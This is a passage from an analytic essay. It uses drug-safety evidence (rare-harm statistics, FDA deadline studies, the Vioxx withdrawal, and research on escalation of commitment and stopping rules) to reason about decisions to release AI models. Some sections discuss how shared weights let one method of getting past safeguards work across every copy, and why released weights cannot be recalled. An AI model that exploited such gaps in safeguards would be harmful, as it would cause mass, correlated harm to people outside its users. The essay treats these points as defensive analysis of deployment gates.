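| US approvals 2001–2019 (Doernberg and colleagues) | 560 | The same | 23.2% |
| US approvals 2011–2015 (Eadie and colleagues) | 174 | Also new or stronger label warnings | 56.3% |
| US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 (Mooghali and colleagues) | 52 | Also new warnings and precautions | 69.2% |
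| US drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 (*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*) | 214 | Safety-related label changes of any kind | 69.2% |

Withdrawals are rare by any of these counts. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 1.4% of the 560 drugs Doernberg's team followed were withdrawn, the same rate as in the earlier, overlapping cohort. Two of the 52 cancer drugs came off the market for safety reasons, and none of the rare-disease drugs did. *How safe are new drugs?* reports a higher rate in Canada, where 19 (3.6%) of the 528 new substances approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons.

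A 2007 law let the FDA order companies to run safety studies after approval and change their labels. Doernberg and colleagues studied whether it had made a difference. Before the law, 20.7% of new drugs had a safety action within five years, and afterwards 14.4% did, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the drugs that had an action in those five years, the median time to it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That is some evidence that stronger powers help regulators act on problems sooner, but other things changed over the same period, and the study couldn't separate their effects from the law's.

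Eadie's team compared drugs on which the FDA's own reviewers disagreed with drugs on which no reviewer dissented. The disputed drugs were less likely to have a later safety action (38.1% against 62.1%) and more likely to carry a boxed warning from the start (47.7% against 31.1%). Eadie and colleagues think the disagreements may have prompted precautions at approval that the FDA would otherwise have had to add later. If the people running a deployment gate record objections and act on them, they might catch some problems that would otherwise come to light only after deployment.

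### What a trial with no cases can rule out

Many of these harms were too rare for the trials to pick up. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of the people who take it, and a trial of *n* patients sees no case at all. If each patient's risk is independent of the others', the probability of that clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, find the rate that would give a clean trial only 5% of the time:

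(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a trial finds no cases of a side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it could be. If none of 1,000 patients has liver failure, the upper limit on its rate is 3 in 1,000, or about 1 in 333. If a million people then take the drug, up to about 3,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion by medical writers to 1975.

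The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. The limit holds only if someone would have noticed a case. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long.

By the rule of three, researchers would have to enrol about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that strikes 1 patient in 10,000. Trials are much smaller than that. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the medicine before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for rare-disease medicines. If none of 333 people suffers a particular harm, researchers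 using the same rule still can't exclude a risk of nearly 1 in 100. The numbers have also been falling, from a median of about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on.

Detecting slow harms requires enough people to take a drug for long enough. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that for long-term medicines against diseases that aren't life-threatening, at least 1,000 people should have taken the drug, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reason for these thresholds. If none of 100 people has a particular harm within a year, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 3%. Even so, only 1 of the 101 rare-disease medicines for chronic use demonstrably met the six-month recommendation.

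Bigger trials didn't clearly protect medicines from later removal. In Bouwman's data, medicines that later left the market for any reason had been tested on a median of 1,710 people, compared with 947 for those still on sale. The difference could be chance, and companies also drop medicines for commercial reasons.

The rule of three applies only when no cases occur in the trial. It suits harms like the rare, fatal brain infection that led to Raptiva's withdrawal, which few patients would get without the drug. Bextra and Zelnorm were withdrawn because of cardiovascular risk, which is a different statistical problem because people have heart attacks anyway. If 0.5% of patients would normally have one in a given year and the drug doubled that, then by the standard formula a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Doctors might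 not notice it either, because each case would look like an ordinary heart attack.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Time pressure on the regulator may be another reason some problems come out late. Until 1992 the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised to finish 90% of reviews within six months for priority drugs and within twelve months, later ten, for the rest.

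Decisions then began to cluster just before the deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate dropped steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before the law.

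Researchers and the FDA have disagreed about whether rushed approvals had more safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA responded that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

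Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. He admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed some too. The percentages represent roughly 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so adding a few missing warnings could cut the ratio from nearly fivefold to threefold. Only 28% of the drugs were in the near-deadline group, so Throckmorton and Carpenter apparently defined "just before" differently.

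The 2011 paper covered approvals from 1993 to 2007 and again found a link. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged this analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that it contained clear errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that might account for the result. After cleaning the data and including those variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

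The difficulty of an application may confound the association. Applications with problems take longer to review, so they are more likely to run up against the deadline, and the drugs may be riskier to begin with. Doernberg and colleagues found that among more recent approvals, drugs whose review took more than 400 days had their first safety action sooner, which fits this explanation. But if difficulty were the only cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have done worst, and in the 2008 data they did better than those approved just before it. Downing's team, working independently with a partly different set of drugs, also found nearly twice the rate of events near the deadline. A real association seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain and nobody has established that the deadline causes it.

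Carpenter and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Their data on FDA advisory committees suggest that rushing to meet a deadline impairs the last stage of a review, when staff work out the label and the plan for managing risks. Reviewers who rush a gate decision might therefore be right about whether to approve but set the wrong conditions. Carpenter and colleagues also note that deadlines may do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

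### Rofecoxib

One of the drugs the FDA approved right at its deadline was rofecoxib (Vioxx), Merck's painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Its selling point was that it should damage the stomach less than older anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review.

Merck then ran a trial, VIGOR, to confirm that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in November 2000 as *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or naproxen, an older drug. Over a median of nine months, the rofecoxib group had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

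The difference could mean either that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. The trial had no placebo group, so its data could not show which. Bombardier and colleagues favoured the second explanation, which Merck also adopted. It was possible, since naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But naproxen would have had to prevent at least around three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

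The FDA added the cardiovascular findings to the label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale. The answer came from a trial that Merck had started to see whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group and was designed to last three years. Bresalier and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005) that, among nearly 2,600 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

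Merck had known the VIGOR results since March 2000, four and a half years before it withdrew rofecoxib. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from trial results to everyone who took the drug, but even a tenth of it would mean at least 8,800 extra cases.

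*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) pooled the randomised trials of the drug in the order their results had appeared. By the end of 2000, the combined data already showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.3. The paper also reviewed studies of naproxen and found a protective effect of only about 14%. It concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier. That judgement was made in hindsight and the interval was wide, but the calculation could have been done at the end of 2000 without data from new patients.

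The delay was not unusual. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examines withdrawals worldwide and finds that, for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was three years. A quarter of these drugs took eight years or more. Drugs whose first report came sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster after that report. Better detection alone would therefore not necessarily have got these drugs off the market sooner.

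### How far the comparison with AI holds

These percentages don't apply directly to AI models, because no AI gate has a record of hundreds of comparable decisions and the events differ too much. The arithmetic of small tests and heavy use still applies, but AI developers can run far more tests. Adding a thousand patients to a trial takes a drug company a great deal of money and time, while a developer can run an automated test 100,000 times. If the model does nothing dangerous in any of those runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 33,000 on the risk per run. But this holds only if the runs resemble real use and the risk in each is independent of the others, and both assumptions are much safer for drugs than for AI.

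Evidence about a drug is easier to combine than evidence about an AI model, because the drug's chemistry is fixed. The rofecoxib that patients took in 2004 was the same substance that Merck had tested in the 1990s, so Jüni's team could combine results from successive trials. An AI developer may have replaced the model under study before the results are in. However, the other medicines that people take with a drug can change. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) notes that the FDA banned the heart drug mibefradil because of dangerous interactions with other medicines. In roughly the same way, an AI model can be safe until someone connects it to a new tool, but new tools for AI appear much more often than new medicines.

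Models also face deliberate attackers. Some people misuse medicines, but hardly anyone tries thousands of combinations to find the most harmful one. A drug's *p* is therefore close to a fixed property of the substance and the people who take it, while the *p* of a model under attack depends on how hard the attackers try and what they have learned from one another. A limit based on ordinary conversations doesn't cover these attacks, however many conversations it includes.

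Early cases give more warning of a harm when cases occur independently. If a drug harms 0.3% of patients independently, a million patients will produce about 3,000 cases. The first few will probably appear among the first thousand patients, which gives doctors and regulators a chance to react before the rest occur. (There are exceptions, such as a contaminated batch.) Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a method that gets past the safeguards of one copy will often work on all of them. There may be no cases for a year and then thousands in a week. Drug surveillance is based on counting early cases, which gives much less warning of a harm like that. The number of users also doesn't limit the number of victims as it mostly does with a drug, because a cyberattack mostly harms people who never used the model.

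A company can recall a drug. Bindel and Seifert count 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers stopped selling 88 of them, often for commercial reasons, and the FDA banned the other 78. (They count rofecoxib as a ban, although Merck itself decided to withdraw it.) A few drugs, such as natalizumab for multiple sclerosis, have returned to the market. Open weights cannot be recalled, but a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug because there is no stock in pharmacies or homes to collect. Rofecoxib stayed on sale because Merck spent more than four years judging the earlier evidence insufficient, not because recalling it was difficult. Merck withdrew the drug within weeks of the colon trial's result.

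## Why do organisations continue after the evidence turns against a project?

Merck kept rofecoxib on the market for four and a half years after one of its own trials had found more heart attacks among the patients taking it. It is hard to tell from one case whether a company was being stubborn or honestly thought the data unclear, so researchers have compared many decisions, in the laboratory and in company records. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or increasing an investment after evidence has turned against it. Escalation does seem to happen, but some of the most famous evidence for it is weaker than its reputation, and some of what looks like escalation is sensible.

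### What past spending should count for

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The standard rule in economics is to ignore it and continue a project only if the expected future benefit exceeds the expected future cost. The future cost includes what the same money and staff could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a product and needs another $10 million to finish it. A rival launches something better, and the company now expects to earn only $8 million from its own version. If it finishes, it ends up with −90 − 10 + 8 = −$92 million. If it stops, it ends up with −$90 million, which is $2 million better. Had it spent only $1 million so far, the totals would be −$3 million and −$1 million, and stopping would still be $2 million better. With *S* for past spending, *B* for the expected future benefit and *C* for the expected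 future cost, the advantage of continuing is

(*B* − *C* − *S*) − (−*S*) = *B* − *C*.

The past spending cancels out, however large it is.

Under the same rule, a company should sometimes finish a bad project. If the product above would earn $12 million, the company should spend the last $10 million, even though it will lose $88 million overall. An outsider who sees only the $88 million loss can't tell whether finishing the project was a mistake. To show that sunk costs influence people, researchers need to compare decisions with different past spending but the same future prospects.

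### The founding experiments

Barry Staw ran the best-known early experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played a financial executive who had to give $10 million in research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Staw varied whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and whether the student had made the first choice or inherited it. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it go badly gave the same division an average of about $13 million. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

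Later researchers have had trouble getting the same result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page lists two attempts to repeat Staw's study. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which registered its plans in advance, found partial support. Staw's experiment alone is weak evidence that personal responsibility makes people escalate, though it may well do so.

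In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tried to isolate the effect of past spending. In their most quoted question, students imagined being president of an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when another firm started selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research money. Other students had to decide whether to start such a project with nothing already spent, and some answered about a company they had no part in.

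| Version of the question | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Your company, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your company, new project for $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your company, new project for $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company, new project for $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The differences are very large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The president with the unfinished plane could get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, while the students deciding on a new project could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. Even someone who ignored the money already spent might find the unfinished project the better deal. But with a better plane already on sale, this probably doesn't account for a gap between 17% and 85%.

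In a variant of the same question, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already spent the money put it at 41% on average, and those who hadn't put it at 34%. At any gate that relies on estimates, people who follow the forward-looking rule exactly will still go wrong if their earlier spending has made their forecast too hopeful.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. They randomly charged 60 people buying season tickets at the Ohio University Theater the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

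This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant, and the result depends on one-sided tests, which are more lenient. The larger discount also had no more effect than the smaller one, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth.

Another of their questions probably doesn't measure the effect of sunk costs. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the expensive trip. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the same two trips, 44 of 86 chose the expensive one. They had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain their choice. Perhaps they took the price as a sign of quality.

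That also weakens Arkes and Blumer's finding that economics courses don't help, which rests on the same ski question. About a third of the students chose the expensive trip whether or not they had studied economics, including a class that had covered sunk costs that semester.

Arkes and Blumer offer two compatible explanations for why past spending influences people's decisions. The first is that people dislike appearing wasteful, and stopping means admitting that the money is gone. The second comes from prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. For example, if a loss feels as large as the square root of its size in millions of dollars, losing a first $1 million feels like 1 unit. For someone already $10 million down, losing another million adds only √11 − √10 ≈ 0.15 units, while winning a million back removes √10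 − √9 ≈ 0.16. An even bet to win or lose $1 million then looks slightly attractive, so people deep in a failing project may take risks they would have refused at the start.

### Drug trials that ran late

Project records show what companies do with their own money, which questionnaires can't. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) uses records of 11,228 drug projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. Each project had completed a phase 1 or phase 2 trial, after which the company had to decide whether to continue to the next phase. Companies terminated 31% of the projects.

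When a company registers a trial, it has to state when it expects to finish. Guenzel and Liu measured how far trials ran past that date, and found an average delay of nearly a year, although the median was only three months. Companies were less likely to drop projects with longer delays, even though a delay adds to the cost of staff and patient monitoring and uses up time in which a patent protects the drug. An additional delay of one standard deviation, about 19 months, was associated with a termination rate about 4 percentage points lower.

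An obvious objection is that late trials might be the better ones. A company could take more care over a promising drug, or test extra doses and learn something useful. Guenzel and Liu dealt with this by looking for delays that had nothing to do with the drug. A hospital can run only so many trials at once, and if other companies bring in theirs, everyone has to compete for patients, staff and equipment. The calculation has four steps:

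1. For every postcode and year, add up the patients taking part in trials there.
2. For each project, work out how much busier each of its sites became between the start and the end of the trial, relative to the site's usual level.
3. Take the site with the largest increase, since a trial can't finish before its slowest site does.
4. Use that increase to predict the delay, and check whether the predicted delay also goes with fewer terminations.

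Economists call a measure like this an instrument. It is valid only if crowding affects the company's decision solely through the delay. Crowded sites might belong to better hospitals that produce more convincing results, but crowding was not meaningfully related to any of 26 measures of hospital quality. A medical breakthrough might also both fill the sites and improve a drug's prospects. To rule that out, Guenzel and Liu recalculated crowding using only trials for other diseases, and the result held.

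With crowding at trial sites as the instrument for delay, each month of delay lowered the termination rate by 0.34 to 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 without the instrument. The instrumented estimates are much less precise. The instrument may also not be independent enough of the project, because crowding is measured up to the trial's actual end. A trial that is late for any reason has more time for its sites to become busier.

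But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Delay was unrelated to the number of doses tested, expected sales, severe side effects during the trial, or an outside firm's forecasts of whether the drug would be approved. Guenzel and Liu also looked at trials with sites abroad, where exchange rates can make a trial more expensive without any change to the drug. A one-standard-deviation increase in costs from exchange rates lowered the termination rate by 1.75 points. If the foreign currency stayed expensive, the next phase would have cost more too, which should have led to more terminations.

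The effect of delay was about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial, though this difference was just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Companies with a new chief executive still terminated fewer late projects, so personal responsibility can't be the whole explanation. The effect was also stronger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price.

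*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found a similar pattern in company takeovers. In some takeovers the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise in the stock market before the deal closes makes the purchase more expensive by chance. An increase in this chance cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile made buyers 8% to 9% less likely to sell the business later. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had bought the business was still in office, according to Guenzel's Wharton faculty page.

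Guenzel and Liu found no clear evidence that the extra persistence put worse drugs on the market. Among drugs that reached patients because of a delay, they estimate about 1% more reported side effects for each additional month, which is not statistically significant. But the estimate is based on only 438 projects, and its margin of error runs from roughly 3% fewer reports to 6% more, so a substantial increase after a long delay is still possible. There was a clear benefit among drugs for rare diseases, where a six-month delay raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. Some patients may therefore have got a treatment because a company was slow to give up. However, companies started fewer new projects after a delay, and the drop was mostly in other diseases.

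An important limit of the study is that Guenzel and Liu kept only trials that had met their goals, so that a termination would not simply reflect a failed trial. Their data therefore show how companies respond to delay and extra cost, but not to evidence that a drug doesn't work or is dangerous.

### Passing one gate after another

Many companies try to avoid escalating their commitment to failing projects by using phase gates like those in drug development, which release money for one stage at a time. In principle, a company spends little in the early stages, while it learns about a project, and commits large sums only to projects that still look good.

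Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied such a process at Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones, and found that projects still escalated. Each project needed a business case, the argument that it would pay off. Early in development, uncertainty made it hard to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were increasingly focused on finishing, which discouraged them from updating the case. Revising a case downwards drew more attention to the project inside the company, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Perhaps senior managers who take an interest in a troubled project start looking for ways to rescue it.

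Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company. Two companies are too few to show how common the problem is, but the researchers' account explains how a project can pass every gate without anyone making an obviously foolish decision. If a project goes ahead unless somebody disproves its business case, reviewers at the early gates have too little information to stop it, and reviewers at the later gates may still be using a forecast that is years old.

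Pay can also encourage managers to continue a project. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, compared drug companies' pay arrangements with their development projects. When a company began to reward managers for moving projects forward, they took more of its own drugs into clinical trials, including less promising ones. Such managers may understand sunk costs and still continue because the company pays them to.

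### When carrying on makes sense

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long review, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people use the word "fallacy" far too freely. Gwern accepts that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations, though maybe not a fixable one, but finds little evidence that they seriously harm individuals. Much of what looks like a fallacy in individuals may be a reasonable way to learn, since someone who always switches to the latest promising idea never finishes anything.

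Past spending can also carry information about the future. Suppose a $5 prize is in one of ten boxes, and it costs $1 to open each. On average you would have to open 5.5 boxes to find it, so the game isn't worth starting. But if you have already opened five empty boxes, you need to open only three more on average, so you should continue. An observer would see someone who had lost $5 and was still paying, and might wrongly call this the sunk cost fallacy.

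Whether it makes sense to continue depends on how the chance of success changes with effort. If you pay $1 to roll a die and win $5 for a six, each roll returns about 83 cents on average, and ten failures don't make the next roll any better. If you are searching boxes for a prize that might not be in any of them, each empty box is also a reason to give up. McAfee and colleagues, whom Gwern quotes, conclude that past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only when the chance of success stays exactly constant.

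One argument for continuing is option value, the value of being able to decide later. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain $9 million or lose $11 million. Committing to finish it has an expected value of −$1 million. But if a $2 million test would reveal the outcome in advance, the company could run the test and stop if the result was bad, raising the expected value to 0.5 × 9 − 2 = $2.5 million. A large surprise often means that the range of possible outcomes is wider than people thought, which makes the right to decide later more valuable. A company may therefore be right to continue for a while after a setback.

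Continuing a project can also be rational, at least for the person in charge, because stopping might damage their reputation. In an interview with the McDonough School of Business, the researcher Charles Dorison said executives had repeatedly told his team about the political damage from abandoning a commitment. Gwern thinks the politicians and officials behind Concorde, the supersonic airliner usually cited as an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, had their own reasons to keep it going. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster, but a loss to the country was not necessarily a loss to those politicians and officials.

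In earlier field studies, of bank loans and basketball players for example, the original investment didn't vary by chance, which left room for explanations of this kind. The drug study is less open to them. Guenzel and Liu compared projects that had all just completed a phase, so a late project was no nearer to the finish than a punctual one. The company also shouldn't learn much about a drug from a delay caused by crowded hospitals. That leaves few good reasons for the company to prefer late projects.

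Guenzel and Liu's study doesn't settle the chief executive's motives. In their model, bad managers tend to be slower and outsiders can't observe ability directly, so the later a project runs, the more outsiders suspect the manager and the worse the manager's prospects are after abandoning it. Continuing is then rational for the manager. The effect was stronger among chief executives with more at stake in the share price, which fits this model. But older chief executives, who have less of a career ahead of them, behaved much like younger ones, and Guenzel and Liu take this as a sign that psychological motives also play a part.

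The evidence is reasonably good that organisations continue some projects because of what they have already put into them. But the average effect is modest. At the median delay of three months, it changed the decision in fewer than one project in a hundred.

### What carries over to an AI release

None of these studies examined a decision about releasing an AI model, so they apply to such decisions only by analogy. The late evidence also differs in kind, because a phone that won't sell eventually costs its maker money, whereas a dangerous model may mostly harm other people.

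A developer can therefore wrongly continue a project without making any sunk-cost error. Suppose a company expects $200 million in future profit from a model, and its customers will gain another $50 million. The model will also do an expected $300 million of harm to outsiders, of which the company would pay a tenth through lawsuits and lost business. The company itself gains 200 − 30 = $170 million from continuing, but the net result for everyone is 200 + 50 − 300 = −$50 million. The cost of training the model appears in neither sum, so teaching the company's leaders to ignore that cost would not change their decision; they would have to count the other $270 million of harm.

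Some of the good reasons for continuing a project are also weaker at a deployment gate. A large training bill may mean that the product is nearly finished, but it isn't evidence about whether the product is safe. When safety is uncertain, option value can even favour waiting. A drug company that starts the next trial can still stop later, and so can a developer that keeps testing a model internally, but a developer that releases the weights can't take them back.

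The findings about chief executives probably transfer better. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model passes the gate, and AI companies develop models quickly enough that the same person will often have approved the training. Drug companies were most reluctant to drop a late project in that situation. Withdrawing a model after release may be even harder, because it means publicly admitting that the approval was a mistake. And if an AI company pays its managers for launches, it will probably launch more doubtful models, as Da Rin and colleagues found for drugs.

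Sony Ericsson's business cases are fairly similar to the reports that AI developers write about a model's risks. Early in training, nobody can show that a model will be dangerous. By the time good tests are possible, the staff may be preparing a launch, and a risk report from an earlier version may still be in use. The effect of extra attention is less predictable for AI models than for phones. Inside the phone company, attention came mainly from people who wanted the phone to succeed, but news of a dangerous model can also attract regulators, journalists and the people it might harm, who have no stake in rescuing the model.

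OpenAI delayed Astra in 2026, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model for security reasons, but neither company cancelled its model. If AI companies behave like drug companies, a long hold for more testing could itself make eventual release more likely, even when the tests add little reassurance. Nobody has checked this, but a developer could start by recording, before a hold begins, what would lead it to cancel the release.

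Unlike a drug company, an AI developer that decides against a public release can still use its model internally for coding and research, as Anthropic reportedly did with its "Model 2". Holding a model back therefore wastes less of the investment than abandoning a drug, which should make it easier to refuse external release. It could also shift the pressure to proceed to the internal gate, where refusing would mean giving up the rest of the investment.

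The weak result on side effects offers little reassurance about AI either. A drug that survived an early gate because of a delay still had to pass later trials and an FDA review. Those checks may have caught most of the drugs that companies should have dropped sooner. An AI developer's own decision is often the last one before release, so fewer people could catch its mistake.

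## Which gate rules make stopping more likely?

A company that knows its managers are slow to give up on failing projects can change how they make the decision. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways of doing this on senior executives. The most effective were committing the executives before launch to a ready-made stopping rule (a condition under which the project must end) and bringing in a new person to make the later decision. Neither completely removed the bias towards continuing.

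### Rules, information and new decision-makers

In a follow-up study, *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), executives had to decide whether to withdraw a new product that was doing badly. In the control condition, 14 of 41 executives (34%) kept it. In the other conditions, between 45% and 100% kept it. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop, so the right answer was apparently not hard to see for someone new to the project.

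Giving the executives better information did not greatly reduce the bias, and neither did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. Some of them ignored their rule when the time came to apply it. A rule that was already written worked better, and a new decision-maker worked marginally better still.

The follow-up helps explain why good information has so little effect. Biyalogorsky's team gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case about a company considering a $2.5 million launch of an improved truck valve. According to an analyst's report in the case, success depended mostly on market share (70%), then on the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%). Two years into the case, market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. Market growth was better than expected, and the sales force was happy. The analyst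 now estimated that keeping the product would be worth much less than selling the equipment. Even so, of the 130 participants who had backed the launch or presumably would have, 68 (52%) kept the product.

Participants who had been more optimistic at the start took a rosier view of the same disappointing market share. Participants also changed their minds about which factors mattered, giving more weight to those with good news and less to those with bad news. As an exaggerated example, suppose a manager scores market share at 2 out of 10, the competitor's response at 5 and growth at 8. With the analyst's weights, the total is

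0.70 × 2 + 0.22 × 5 + 0.08 × 8 ≈ 3.1.

If the manager moves 30 percentage points of weight from market share to growth, the total rises to about 4.9. The product now looks average, although the manager has reported every fact correctly. Something similar could happen at a deployment gate if a model fails one of six safety tests and the staff then decide that this test was the least relevant. They can prevent this by fixing each test's weight before they see any results.

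Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that participants continued mainly because of these biased beliefs, not because they felt responsible for the launch. Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, with a promotion at stake, while others had only sent anonymous forecasts to a boss who decided. After the researchers accounted for beliefs, responsibility no longer had a statistically significant effect. But it still multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.2, a less precise estimate than the 2.3 before the adjustment. So the experiment shows that people can escalate without having made the first decision, but it is weak evidence that responsibility doesn't matter. Guenzel and Liu's drug data suggest that it does.

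Still, a new decision-maker may not help much if they share the old beliefs, as a deputy might after hearing for a year that a model is safe. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project and requiring decision-makers to write down how they might be wrong. They also cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

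Replacing people may be a mistake when they first assessed the decision as a real option, which treats an early investment as buying the right to decide later. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), people who had made the first assessment in this format saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Perhaps people find it harder to dismiss an event that they had already treated as the point at which to reconsider. A company could therefore ask the team that approves a model to name the findings that would reverse the approval, and keep that team involved when the findings arrive.

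### When a rival's project fails

Managers may also stop a project because of evidence from outside the company. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drug projects in phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014 to see how companies responded when a competitor's project failed in phase 2 or 3. A competitor's failure leaves more customers for the remaining companies, but it can be a sign that the science doesn't work. To separate these effects, Krieger classified each failed project by whether it aimed at the same disease as the company's own project and whether it used the same technology, meaning the same biological target and action.

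| The rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

Across all types of failure, the average effect was negligible. Companies reacted when the news was about their own technology.

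One example is a group of cancer drugs called IDO inhibitors. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its version had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover. Krieger roughly estimates that if companies had not learned from one another, they would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase 2 trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

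Two similar drugs might also fail separately because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and concluded that shared flaws did not explain the results. But the study doesn't show that the extra terminations were correct. A company may have dropped a good drug because a rival ran a poor trial.

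Companies paid less attention to any competitor's news when their own project was in its final stage of trials. In Krieger's model, a company's belief that its project will succeed is

*p* = *u* × (public evidence) + (1 − *u*) × (its own evidence),

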